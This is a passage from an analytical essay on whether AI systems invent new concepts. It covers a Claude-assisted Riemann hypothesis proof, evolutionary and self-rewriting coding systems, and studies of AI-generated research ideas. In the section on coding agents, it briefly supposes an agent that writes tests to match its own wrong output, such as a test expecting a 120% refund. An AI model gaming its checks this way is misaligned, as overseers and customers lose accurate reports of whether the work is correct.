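A higher multiplicity gives a better limit on N. Differentiating reveals multiplicity because at a zero of multiplicity 3, for example, the polynomial's first two derivatives are also zero. The argument is hard to transfer to ordinary primes because, as Alpöge puts it, multiplicity over the integers would correspond to something like differentiating whole numbers.

The new proof imitates multiplicity with theta lifts. Number theorists have used theta lifts for decades to turn one highly symmetric function into another that belongs to a different group of symmetries. For a sum over the primes up to X, the proof applies a chain of about √X lifts, or about a thousand for primes up to a million.

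Alpöge says he chose the overall direction. He had been combining two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, one of which he says was itself new, and he guided the work to the right analogous situation. Claude then suggested the length of the chain, and he says it made tens of similar contributions. Steven Strogatz of Cornell also thought Alpöge had played a central role in telling Claude which ideas to explore. But the only first-hand account of who did what is Alpöge's, and he works for Anthropic, which sells Claude.

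### What mathematicians have found in it so far

Many early reports repeated Alpöge's remark that a written version of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. On 23 November, he said he had been joking about the length, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Two days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce two much shorter versions in Lean. The compact one has about 76,000 lines, about 1/230 the length of the original. The other has about 300,000 lines and is meant to be easier to follow.

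Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo, who has checked the compact version, has also published a 265-page account of the ideas with the help of several AI systems. The account still has gaps. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that he explains the basic argument in 15 steps, which connect the primes with elliptic curves, complex multiplication and theta functions. One of the central ideas is to construct objects that are highly divisible but cannot be very large. For example, a whole number that is divisible by 2¹⁰⁰ and smaller than 2¹⁰⁰ has to be zero. Limits of this kind replace the degree used in Stepanov's argument. AI systems also wrote much of two longer accounts, of 1,687 and 1,155 pages, and nobody has yet completed an independent review of them.

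In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador writes that, as far as mathematicians can tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics. He compares Claude's approach to the brute-force search with which Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, and supports his view with a map of the fields the proof draws on. One measure is the effective number of fields, which is 1 if all the steps are in the same field and N if they are spread evenly over N fields. Another is the share of links between steps that join two different fields.

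Zador says that he is not a mathematician and that he generated the map automatically. Its measures also have little to do with new concepts, since a proof can introduce a very important concept without leaving one field, or range over twenty fields using only textbook definitions.

The mathematicians Hindustan Times interviewed are less certain. At first glance, Keating thought the proof used "completely different ingredients" from the familiar ones in OpenAI's weaker result. James Maynard, also at Oxford, said it was too early to tell how much of it is "theory-building" and how much uses existing techniques. Since then, Rubinstein's account has made the proof look more like a surprising connection between known subjects. But a chain of theta lifts that plays the role of multiplicity could turn out to be a new primitive in the same sense as an eigenvalue, because it can be defined completely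 in old terms and makes a previously unreachable proof possible. It is still unclear whether it is only a trick for this one theorem.

Even the connection may meet a standard that Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, set in March. He said that problems like the Riemann hypothesis are prized because a solution would need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between two previously unconnected areas. In Boden's terms, such a connection would be combinational creativity, which can happen within a frame. So a solution could justify Tao's high opinion of the problem without being evidence of frame change.

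### Who has used the ideas again

The best-documented case of people building on AI mathematics began with a failed attempt to settle the Riemann hypothesis. In late July, Jarred Sumner of Anthropic gave the problem to an unreleased version of Claude. Claude tried more than 600 lines of attack without success, so they chose a more realistic goal. The result was an August preprint by Alpöge and R. Furman, which shows that more than two thirds of the zeros lie on Riemann's line and are simple (have multiplicity 1). The best-known earlier result, by Brian Conrey, was that more than two fifths of the zeros are on the line.

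Other mathematicians took this up within weeks. Live Science reports that Youness Lamzouri of the University of Lorraine found a new, more intuitive proof and went further. In October, a preprint by Knausgård raised the proportion slightly, to 67.35%. A November paper, *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026), cites all three, along with Alpöge's announcement of the full proof. The subject is still relevant after that announcement because the Riemann hypothesis places every zero on the line but doesn't determine whether the zeros are simple.

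However, Lamzouri took up Claude's result but replaced the method, which is almost the opposite of reusing a concept. Citations can therefore be a misleading measure of a proof's conceptual influence.

Axiom Math has come closer to reusing the method of the Riemann proof. Root.cz reports that on 29 November the company announced it had extended the method to the zeta functions of certain other number systems. An independent check confirmed that the Lean code compiles, but the code assumes three outside theorems without proving them. Someone still has to verify that these assumptions match the published theorems.

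There may be an earlier case. The timeline in Alpöge's note begins on 6 October with OpenAI's announcement of a "Stepanov determinant". If the Riemann proof uses an idea from that work, then the idea went from one company's model to use with another's within six weeks. We can't tell from the timeline how much Alpöge and Claude took from OpenAI's work, but the shortened proof should make this easier to investigate.

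### Solving problems and building theories

Most mathematicians disappointed by the Riemann proof don't doubt that it is correct. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." Radziwiłł made a similar complaint to Quanta Magazine, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. For him, the object of mathematics is the question "why?", which the proof doesn't answer.

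Mathematicians have long distinguished between solving problems and building theories. William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal for his work on geometry, argued in a 1994 essay that mathematicians succeed by enabling people to think more clearly about mathematics, not by filling a quota of definitions, theorems and proofs. David Bessis takes a related view in his book *Mathematica*, describing mathematics as a way of training intuition, with formal proofs in a supporting role.

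Tao has drawn practical conclusions from this view. In his public lecture at last summer's International Congress of Mathematicians, he asked mathematicians to place less value on being first to prove something and more on "proof digestion". He said the most valuable part of digestion is finding a result's "right proof rather than its first proof". In an October interview, he predicted an industrial era in which mathematics would become much larger in scale and lose some of the romance of the lone genius. The New Indian Express quotes a harsher remark he made after the Riemann announcement, that mathematicians had learned almost nothing from the work, which he compared to strip-mining.

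Other mathematicians reject the view that problem solving is the lesser activity. In *The Two Cultures of Mathematics* (2000), Gowers argued that fields such as combinatorics also accumulate general ideas, usually as principles and techniques rather than grand definitions. One such principle is that when you need a structure with no obvious pattern, a random one will often do. Someone who looked only for new definitions would miss most of what combinatorialists have learned from one another.

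How much this dispute matters for step 1 depends on why theories are valuable. If they are valuable mainly because they make later proofs short enough to find, then pressure to shorten proofs could lead a system to build them. DreamCoder does this on a small scale, and the reduction of the Riemann proof from 17 million lines to 76,000 could be a larger example. But deleting detours also shortens a proof, and Alpöge has said that the original code contained many unnecessary developments.

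If a theory is valuable mainly because it helps people understand, the shortest version isn't necessarily the best. Anthropic's readable version of the proof is about four times as long as its compact one. Some of the difference may be comments and formatting, but people also tend to prefer a few extra steps with familiar meanings to a dense argument. Cao and Yang's principle of minimum description length would favour the compact version. A system trained on that principle alone might build theories that help it find proofs but that people can barely use.

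Mathematicians are revising some of their own standards in response to these systems, though so far the systems have only given them reasons to do so. When proofs were scarce, being first to prove a theorem was a fairly good sign that someone had understood something new. It is a weaker sign now, and Tao's proposal would change what earns credit. The Clay Institute's prize rules already require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, in addition to correctness.

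### Why a few months may be too short

The most obvious reply to the claim that AI mathematics lacks new concepts is that people often recognise new concepts late. Galois died in 1832, but his main work wasn't published until 1846, and it was decades before mathematicians generally treated groups as a subject of their own. In the introduction to *Terence Tao*, an interview from March, Dwarkesh Patel makes the same point about astronomy. Copernicus put the sun at the centre with the planets on circular orbits, and his model at first made worse predictions than Ptolemy's older earth-centred one, so an early judgement could have missed its value. Patel writes that correct ideas can take decades or even millennia to confirm.

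A simple calculation shows how weak the evidence is. Suppose that we think it equally likely that a proof does or doesn't contain a lasting new concept. Suppose also that if it does, there is a 10% chance that someone will recognise the concept within a few months. If nobody has recognised one by then, the probability that the proof contains one falls only from 50% to

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 47%.

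If the chance of early recognition were 60%, the same silence would reduce the probability to about 29%. That chance is probably rising, because readers of the Riemann proof have models that can shorten and explain it, and Sernau's group needed only five days for a task that would once have taken years. So if no concept from this year's proofs is in wider use after two or three years, that will be much stronger evidence than it would have been in Galois's time.

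### Counting reused definitions

Lean can replace some of this waiting and guessing with measurement. Every theorem in a Lean library contains a record of the definitions and lemmas its proof uses, so a program can trace which later proofs depend on a given definition. This tracing could be used to test whether machine-written proofs introduce useful concepts.

1. List every definition in a machine-written archive that isn't in Mathlib.
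2. Remove definitions that are equivalent to existing ones, and those that only serve to organise the code.
3. After a fixed period, collect Lean proofs of *other* theorems by people and systems that didn't produce the archive.
4. Count how many of these proofs depend on each remaining definition, directly or through a lemma.
5. For the definitions with the highest counts, give a prover the same tasks and the same budget without the definition, and measure how many it can still solve.
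6. Compare the results with those for definitions of the same age that people wrote.

Step 3 is needed because a proof may use its own definitions thousands of times even if no other proof ever uses them. In the tests of LEGO-Prover, no retrieved lemma appeared word for word in more than one proof. Counting uses instead of definitions is also consistent with Thurston's objection to quotas, since a system can't improve its score by writing more definitions. Step 5 protects against definitions that spread only because models copy whatever they find in the library. Step 6 protects against expecting too much, since most definitions that people write probably go unused outside the project they were written for.

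Researchers could begin with the Riemann proof, since it now exists in three versions. A definition that appears in all three, even under different names, is more likely to be a useful concept than one dropped from a shorter version. They could then check whether Axiom Math's extension also uses that definition. The three versions aren't independent, because Anthropic made the shorter ones from the original, so some definitions may remain only because the original used them.

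A human-written proof of the same theorem would make a better comparison, and there may soon be one. Alessandro Maria Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, has worked for almost twelve years on a different approach without AI. His 940-page draft isn't ready for publication, but Conrad, who supervised his doctorate, considers it credible and without major gaps. If Masullo finishes it and someone translates it into Lean, researchers could compare how many definitions from each proof are later useful elsewhere.

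The test would miss the kind of knowledge Gowers described, because a technique such as choosing a structure at random may never appear as a definition. A tool like Stitch, which finds recurring fragments in programs, might find some of these techniques if someone adapted it to proofs. The test also would not show who invented a concept. If the chain of theta lifts turns out to be widely useful, Lean's records will show which proofs rely on it, but only the logs of Alpöge's work with Claude could show how much of the idea came from each of them.

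## Programs that search for and rewrite programs

Some coding systems log every program a language model writes, the earlier program it was based on and the score it received, so researchers can trace a successful program back to its first version. This makes coding a good place to check step 1 of the argument, that current successes come from search within a frame that people supplied.

### The loop in FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

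Google DeepMind's FunSearch and its successor AlphaEvolve improve programs by selecting the better ones and generating new variants from them. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes the newer system.

1. A person supplies a complete starting program, which can be crude, and marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change. They also write an evaluator, a function that runs a program and returns one or more scores.
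2. AlphaEvolve picks a parent program from its database and a few others as inspiration, and puts them into a prompt with their scores.
3. A language model proposes changes to the parent.
4. The evaluator runs the changed program. It can start with easy cases and drop programs that do badly on them.
5. AlphaEvolve adds the new program to the database. Good programs are more likely to become parents, but the database also preserves some variety, so that the search doesn't end up with small variations on a single program.

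FunSearch evolves only one function of up to 10 or 20 lines and needs millions of proposals from the model, whereas AlphaEvolve can evolve hundreds of lines with only thousands of proposals. *CodeEvolve* (2025) points out that FunSearch inserts its function into a fixed solver. For instance, the solver might build a mathematical object by repeatedly adding the highest-ranked piece that breaks no rule, while FunSearch rewrites the function that ranks the pieces.

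### One multiplication fewer

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices. Adding before multiplying can sometimes reduce the number of multiplications. For example, ac + bc takes two multiplications, but the equivalent (a + b)c takes one. The textbook method for two 2 × 2 matrices takes 8 multiplications, and in 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes 7. A 4 × 4 matrix is a 2 × 2 arrangement of 2 × 2 blocks, so using Strassen's method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 for matrices of complex numbers, the first improvement in this setting in 56 years.

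Mathematicians already knew how to write a large class of matrix multiplication methods as lists of products, so AlphaEvolve didn't have to work out what a method looks like. Each product multiplies a weighted sum of the first matrix's entries by a weighted sum of the second's, and each entry of the answer is a weighted sum of these products. A 4 × 4 matrix has 16 entries, so each product needs 16 weights for the first matrix, 16 for the second and 16 for the answer. With 48 products, that makes 2,304 weights, which have to satisfy 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 equations.

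People also supplied a standard search program that gradually adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The evaluator ran each new version of this program from several random starting points, rounded the weights to the nearest whole or half number so that the method would be exact, and recorded the smallest number of products. Over 15 rounds of changes, AlphaEvolve added random noise, altered the starting weights and introduced a penalty for weights far from a whole or half number. The penalty is a new criterion in a limited sense, because it changes what the evolved program minimises. But the evaluator still counted products, and the prompt had included a request for weights close to whole numbers, so this success fits step 1 closely.

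The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubts that the result matters much. In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (Davis, 2025), he notes that multiplying two complex numbers takes three ordinary multiplications, so for matrices of real numbers the new method needs between 50 and 144. He also discusses AlphaEvolve's arrangement of 593 spheres around a central sphere of the same size in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record. One of the papers that had reached 592 did so as a by-product of a general study of geometric symmetries. AlphaEvolve's evaluator would score the 593 arrangement higher, but Davis, who says he is no expert, thinks the general study is more likely to lead to further mathematics.

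Davis also complained that DeepMind hadn't reported how much human time and how many failed attempts went into the results. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering which constraints and scores would guide it to valid solutions. So people supplied a frame at the start and kept revising it as they saw what the system produced.

### What the search changes

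A better score can come from a new algorithm or from better settings for an old one. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examines which is more common in 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve, on 16 tasks in mathematics and competitive programming. A language model sorted the edits into nine types, and its labels showed substantial overall agreement with a human's on a sample of 200 edits.

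The most common type of edit adjusted a program's numerical settings. Changes to the program's structure were rarer, but their odds of raising the score were 1.55 times those of other edits. For edits that brought in an outside library, the odds were 3.58 times as high, but there were only 104 of these, and the model and the human didn't agree well on which edits belonged in this category. If the finding is right, these systems did best when they used code that human programmers had already written.

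Pelleriti and colleagues then took 36 programs from the middle of runs, kept their structure and let a standard optimiser try 24 combinations of numerical settings. This improved 22 of them. Of the 15 tuned programs that the researchers could compare with the best program from the whole run, 13 did at least as well. The researchers also found that about 30% of the lines the systems added were identical to lines they had deleted earlier.

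So on these tasks, the later part of the search seems to have produced few new ideas. The early part is harder to judge because tuning cannot explain where a program's structure came from. The runs were also short (100 attempts each) and used weaker models than the best ones of late 2026.

### Changing the search strategy

AlphaEvolve chooses parents by rules that stay the same throughout a run. Liu, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *EvoX*, describe a system that rewrites these rules when progress stalls. A strategy in EvoX decides which programs to show the model and whether to ask for a small refinement, a redesign or any change it likes. After W attempts, EvoX scores the strategy with the formula

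J = (s₁ − s₀) × log(1 + s₀) / √W

where s₀ is the best program's score at the start of the period and s₁ is the best score at the end. The logarithm gives more credit for improving a program that was already good. With W = 10, a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 earns about 0.013, and a rise from 0.7 to 0.8 earns about 0.017. If the improvement is too small, a language model writes a new strategy after seeing earlier strategies, their scores and a summary of the current programs.

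In one task, EvoX had to write a program that removes noise from a changing signal without delaying it too much. It began by choosing earlier programs at random to modify. After 20 attempts it switched to refining the best program, which didn't help. After 40 attempts it started combining programs with different strengths, such as smoothness and speed, and this produced the largest gain. Its final score was 34.1% higher than that of a search that chose at random throughout. On 172 competitive programming problems, EvoX had a median score of 75.5 out of 100, against 56.2 for the best system it was compared with.

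A new search strategy doesn't change which programs are available or how success is tested. It lets the system find more solutions in a given time, as a faster computer would. Some of the programs EvoX finds are more relevant to whether a system can revise its concepts. In a task that involved recognising networks despite noise, EvoX switched from counting the changes needed to turn one network into another to comparing summaries of their patterns of links. This changed how the networks were represented, although the aim was still to raise a fixed score.

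### Agents that rewrite their own code

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) goes further by changing the agent that writes the programs. The system starts with a simple coding agent that has one tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each round, it chooses an agent from an archive of agents. The chosen agent studies the logs of its own attempts at coding tasks, proposes a new feature for itself and writes the code. The modified agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

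After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of a set of tasks from SWE-bench, which tests whether agents can fix problems in real software. The first agent solved 20.0%. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the share of tasks solved rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The language model's weights stayed the same throughout. Zhang and colleagues think SWE-bench tasks are probably in the models' training data. This may have inflated both SWE-bench scores, but it doesn't easily explain why the same model did better with different code around it.

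The new code also helped when Zhang and colleagues switched to a later model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With that model, the original agent solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. One improvement was a tool that replaces a particular passage instead of a whole file. Human programmers have had such tools for decades, but this one is a new primitive for the agent because the agent's descendants can use it as a single operation.

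The archive also keeps agents whose value isn't obvious yet. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents. Versions of the system that always built on the latest agent, or always used the original agent to make the changes, did worse. However, the system could not alter the benchmarks, the archive or the rule for choosing parents.

According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine, by Wang and colleagues, chooses which agents to develop by combining the results of each agent's clade (the agent and all its descendants). Suppose agent A solves 40% of tasks but its descendants average 35%, while agent B solves 36% and its descendants average 45%. By this measure, B is the better agent to develop.

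This is a practical response to the verifier gap, since it judges a change by what later agents achieve with it. Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, perfect knowledge of this measure would be enough to simulate the proof-based machine in Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines*. A real system has to estimate the measure from the descendants it has produced so far, and it can't detect a benefit that the benchmark doesn't test, even over many generations.

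### Inventing tasks and collecting skills

Other systems change the problems they work on. POET evolves tasks and solutions together. In its best-known version, simulated two-legged walkers cross obstacle courses, and POET creates new courses by altering ones the walkers have already learned to cross. It keeps courses that are neither too easy nor too hard and tries walkers from one course on others, since a skill learned on rough ground might help with gaps. Cao and Yang credit POET for dropping the assumption that tasks are fixed, but its designers still decide what makes a task new or solvable. POET can vary the obstacles, for example by widening a gap, but it can't create a different kind of problem, such as one in arithmetic.

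Voyager plays the computer game Minecraft. A language model proposes a goal and writes code to achieve it, and Voyager stores successful code as a skill that later skills can use. Momennejad and Raileanu object that nothing guarantees that the set of skills is minimal, and that the language model's weights determine how Voyager combines them. A more important limitation for the vocabulary gap seems to be that Minecraft players had already named and described most of the things worth doing in the game, so a model trained on their writing has less to invent.

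| System | What it changes | What people fix |
|---|---|---|
| FunSearch | One function | The rest of the program and the evaluator |
| AlphaEvolve | Marked parts of a program, and optionally some of its own prompts | The problem and the evaluator |
| EvoX | Programs and the search strategy | The evaluator, the formula for J and the three kinds of edit |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its own tools and working methods | The language model, the benchmarks and the rule for choosing parents |
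| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Its own code | The benchmark and the way of crediting ancestors |
| POET | Tasks and the agents that solve them | The kinds of obstacle and the limits on difficulty |
| Voyager | Its immediate goals and its library of skills | The game, the language model and the general aim of exploring |

Step 1 is correct that people chose the overall standard of success for all seven systems. Its claim that people also supplied the concepts is less accurate for the Darwin Gödel Machine and Voyager, which build up tools and skills they didn't have at the start.

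### The ladder from L0 to L3

Cao and Yang rank systems on four levels, according to how they search, whether they can add to their vocabulary and whether they control their own verifier.

- **L0**: The system produces an answer without a loop for testing and improving it. Ordinary chatbots belong here.
- **L1**: The system repeatedly proposes solutions, tests them with a fixed verifier and improves them. Examples are FunSearch, AlphaEvolve, coding agents with unit tests, and theorem provers that use a proof checker.
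- **L2**: The system can also extend its representation, for example by storing new abstractions, but people still supply the kind of task and the standard of success. Cao and Yang place DreamCoder, Stitch and automated research systems here.
- **L3**: The system notices that its frame is inadequate, invents new primitives, reuses them in different domains and revises its standards. Cao and Yang know of no system that clearly does this.

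AlphaEvolve seems correctly placed at L1 when it works on a single problem. It may write a new function that later programs inherit, but it doesn't normally reuse that function on other problems, whereas DreamCoder uses its library across a whole family of tasks.

Other placements are more doubtful. Automated research systems are at L2 because they search over ideas, experimental designs and drafts of papers as well as code. But a system could do all of that with borrowed concepts, without achieving what DreamCoder did. The Red Queen Gödel Machine doesn't fit any level well. It can replace its evaluator, which goes beyond L2, but Cao and Yang don't credit it with addressing the vocabulary gap, the step that distinguishes L2 from L1. They also plot systems on a chart with separate axes for vocabulary and verifier, which suits such cases better than a ladder.

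### Does a coding agent have a fixed vocabulary?

The most questionable placement is coding agents with unit tests at L1. That level makes sense for an agent that has to write one function and pass ten tests, but less so for one that works on a large software project for months.

A project can be large without changing its frame. In 2026, Jarred Sumner, who had also set Claude to work on the Riemann hypothesis, ported Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The task was large, but nobody had to decide what Bun was for. The existing program determined how the new one should behave, and the given tests could compare the two.

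But even porting a program to another language can require new concepts. Rust's compiler, which turns code into something a computer can run, normally requires the code to make clear which part of a program is responsible for each piece of memory. Zig leaves more of the memory management to the programmer. A programmer porting code from Zig to Rust may therefore have to define types for relationships that were only implicit in the Zig code.

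A new type can change the standard of success as well as the vocabulary. Suppose an agent maintains an airline's booking software, which has recurring bugs because some functions use local time and others use universal time. The agent defines a separate type for each and a function to convert between them. The compiler now rejects any code that compares a local time with a universal one, a comparison it previously accepted.

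The agent could go further and create a domain-specific language, a small programming language for one kind of work. An airline might use one to write refund rules such as "80% if cancelled a week before departure". If the company then requires all refund rules to be written in this language, the agent has changed which solutions are allowed. The agent can also write tests for the rules, such as a check that no refund exceeds the fare.

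In this sense, the agent's vocabulary isn't fixed. Its definitions also remain in the project's files, where it can find, test and reuse them, so the files meet much of what Cao and Yang require of a lasting store for primitives. Cao and Yang's example of an evaluation procedure that grows with the system is writing unit tests for newly created code, which coding agents can already do.

Programmers have long used separate types for different kinds of time, so the agent may only be applying a concept from its training data. The test for reused Lean definitions would work here too and could show whether a definition is useful, but researchers would also have to compare the definition with existing software to find out whether it's new.

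The other reason is that an agent that writes both the code and the tests can make the tests too easy. If a refund function wrongly returns 120% of the fare, the agent could write a test that expects 120%. The airline's standard is still whether customers receive the right amount, and the agent can't change that standard. The agent has added its own criteria, but they are useful only as far as they help meet the airline's.

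An agent whose definitions prove useful across many tasks in the project should count as L2 by the standards Cao and Yang apply to DreamCoder. That would weaken step 1 as a claim about vocabulary but leave it largely intact as a claim about the standard of success.

### Can a system partly reach L3?

To reach L3, a system has to close both gaps, choose which problems are worth pursuing and reuse its concepts across different domains. A system that did all of this except revise its standards would remain at L2 along with Stitch. No system has reached L3, but that is compatible with a great deal of progress towards it.

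The same criteria would put some famous human work at L2. Galois, for example, answered an inherited question with a proof of the usual kind, and other people did most of the work of extending his concept of a group to new fields. Mathematics as a whole might qualify for L3, since over the centuries mathematicians have chosen new problems, invented concepts and changed their standards of proof. But the fair comparison is then with a large population of AI agents and the people who work with them, over a similar range of problems, not with a single agent on a single task.

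A more informative record would list the parts of L3 separately: who chose the problem, which primitives the system added, how often others reused them, and whether any change of standard held up against evidence the system didn't control. The airline's agent might score well on added primitives and badly on choosing its own problems. Galois's work would score very highly on reuse, but only if reuse were counted over several decades.

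## Experiments on original ideas and unfamiliar rules

A system at L3 would choose its own problems. Researchers can test part of this ability without waiting decades by asking language models for research ideas and comparing them with human scientists' ideas. They can also put a model into an unfamiliar game and see whether it works out the rules and goal by itself.

### AI research ideas compared with human ones

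In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) tried to give models and people the same starting point. For each of 11,683 papers from machine-learning conferences and the journal Nature Communications, a language model identified the main idea and a few earlier studies that had probably led to it. The researchers gave the titles and abstracts of those earlier studies to nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and asked each for one new idea. One of the nine, GPT-5.4-mini, then sorted all the ideas, including its own, into seven types of research gap and seven types of contribution. Its labels agreed well with human ones on a sample of 150.

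The models mostly proposed connecting things. Depending on the model, 47.1% to 64.2% of ideas started from the observation that two lines of work were disconnected, compared with 12.1% of the human ideas. In a closer look at two models, "integrate" was the main verb in 34.2% of their ideas and 2.35% of the human ones. People were much more likely to propose replacing one part of an existing method (9.13% of their ideas, against 0.92% of the models').

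To measure how evenly the ideas were spread over the seven types of gap, Chen and colleagues used normalised entropy:

H = −(1/log₂ 7) × Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of ideas in each category. H is 1 if all seven shares are equal and 0 if every idea is in the same category. H was 0.926 for the human ideas and between 0.550 and 0.758 for the models' ideas.

Boden calls the joining of existing ideas "combinational creativity". The category closest to inventing a primitive is "formal derivation", which covers new theories and conceptual distinctions, but also ordinary proofs. It contained 168 of the 11,683 ideas from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and 226 of the ideas from DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

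In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) tested agents that can search the literature and revise their own proposals. They combined four agent systems and a simple one-step prompt with five language models, and generated 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas. Each run started from five related papers, and every prompt asked for something novel.

Tang and Yang compared the ideas using an embedding, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The distance between two lists is 0 if, as vectors, they point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles.

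| Measure | AI ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between ideas in the same research area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Average distance from the five starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Share of the next year's most common keywords covered | 28.5% | 36.5% |
| Citation score (for AI ideas, the average of the 20 most similar human papers) | 0.387 | 0.492 |

The AI ideas were more alike than the human papers in every field except mathematics, out of twelve fields. Tang and Yang also had a model check whether each AI idea contained a research question or a method missing from its five starting papers. About 90% had a new method, but 10.5% had a new question. Their main analysis does not apply this check to human papers, so we can't tell whether 10.5% is lower than the human rate.

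Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, asked scientists to judge AI ideas about their own research. They invited the scientists behind 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and 6,749 took part. For each preprint, a model extracted the research question and background but left out the scientists' hypotheses. Twenty-six models then proposed their own hypotheses. The scientists rated these for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their own willingness to adopt them, giving 25,139 sets of ratings.

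Models that answer without first working through the problem tended to propose very similar hypotheses. Reasoning models, which do work through it, proposed more varied ones, though Bao and colleagues could not establish whether these were more or less varied than people's. All 26 models proposed fewer null hypotheses than the scientists did. A null hypothesis states that there is no effect or difference, for example that a drug doesn't affect sleep. Bao and colleagues suggest this is because scientists rarely publish such claims, so training data contains few of them.

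A shortage of null hypotheses is a weakness within a frame, because denying that a drug affects sleep uses the same concepts as asserting it. The shortage could still matter for changing frames. Physicists gave up the concept of the ether, the supposed medium of light, partly because they failed to detect the Earth's motion through it.

### Ideas that researchers are unlikely to have

Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, built a system to look for sensible ideas that researchers would probably miss. They extracted short technical statements from 16,068 papers about language models and grouped similar statements into 273 "atoms". They then trained two small models:

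1. A *coherence* model learned which atoms appear together in papers. It gives a high score to a combination that looks like a plausible paper.
2. An *availability* model learned which atoms belong together in a researcher's work. It gives a high score to a combination that is close to the past work of a group of authors.

The system ranks combinations with the formula

F = (1 − β) × C + β × U

where C is coherence and U is unavailability, each measured in standard deviations from the average. With β = 0.7, a combination with C = 1 and U = 2 scores 1.7, while one with C = 2 and U = 1 scores only 1.3.

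Artiles and colleagues scored all 3,353,896 sets of three atoms and kept the best 300. They also had Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro choose 300 sets from the same list, either in separate conversations or all in one. Claude then wrote up the sets from every method as short proposals. The table gives the effective number of different ideas, which would be 1 if all 300 sets were identical and 300 if no two shared an atom.

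| Method | Effective number of different ideas | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent but unavailable sets | 225.2 | 4.03 |
| Claude, separate conversations | 56.5 | 4.03 |
| Claude, one conversation | 197.9 | Not rated |
| Gemini, separate conversations | 97.4 | 3.68 |
| Gemini, one conversation | 182.7 | Not rated |
| Random sets | 250.4 | 3.75 |

The ratings are weak evidence because ten people each rated one idea per method. Two of the researchers also co-founded a company that sells research-discovery tools.

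A test against later papers is more informative. Artiles and colleagues rebuilt the system using only papers from before 2025, took its top 10,000 combinations out of about 1.14 million, and counted how many appeared in papers from 2025. With β = 0, so that only coherence counted, the system found 762 of the 2,424 combinations in those papers, compared with about 21 expected by chance. Only 29 of the 762 were new, meaning that they hadn't appeared in earlier papers, compared with 12 expected by chance. Raising β to 0.4 increased the number of new combinations to 40, but at 0.6 it fell to 16, not far above chance, and at 0.9 the system found none. Artiles and colleagues point out that ideas nobody is well placed to have may take longer than a year to appear, but so far there is little evidence that raising β as high as 0.7 leads to ideas that scientists later take up.

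The system could be very useful to researchers even if it invents no concepts. Artiles and colleagues acknowledge that it can only recombine what is already in the literature, and that it would need a way to add atoms to produce new primitives.

### What the measures reward

Random sets of atoms were the most varied, so a measure of variety doesn't separate originality from noise. Similarly, a proposal to treat malaria with medieval church bells would be far from past papers on malaria.

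Distance may not even match what scientists mean by novelty. Bao and colleagues tested several automatic measures, including the distance between an idea and its background text, which is similar to one of Tang and Yang's measures. All of them were about as accurate as guessing when predicting which of two ideas a scientist had rated as more novel.

The comparison with human follow-on papers has another problem. Tang and Yang counted a paper as follow-on work if it cited at least one of the five starting papers, so it might have had little to do with the other four. Because the agents had all five as their starting context, we would expect their ideas to stay closer to the five as a group even if the agents were as adventurous as people. The keyword measure rewards ideas that use the next year's most common terms. Inventing a concept that nobody else used for a decade would earn no credit.

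Expert ratings have the opposite bias. In the survey by Bao and colleagues, scientists rated ideas that resembled their own as less novel but more feasible and more likely to be true, and they were more willing to adopt them. A one-point increase in an idea's estimated probability raised willingness to adopt it by 0.31 points, compared with only 0.12 for novelty. Mathematicians of Bombelli's time might have considered √−121 highly novel and still refused to use it.

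Experts also disagree with one another. Bao and colleagues looked at 26,731 conference submissions and found that when one reviewer preferred one paper to another, a second reviewer agreed only 61% of the time. A model they trained on the scientists' ratings predicted which of two biology ideas a scientist would find more novel 69% of the time. Such a model could help filter ideas, but it has learned current taste, and Bao and colleagues note that scientific communities keep revising the criteria behind that taste.

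Some of the narrowness comes from how researchers sample the ideas. Claude's 300 choices amounted to 56.5 different ideas when made in separate conversations and 197.9 when it could see its earlier choices. Chen and colleagues asked for one idea at a time, so no model could see its earlier ideas and avoid repeating them. Human researchers usually know what their colleagues are working on and have reasons to do something else.

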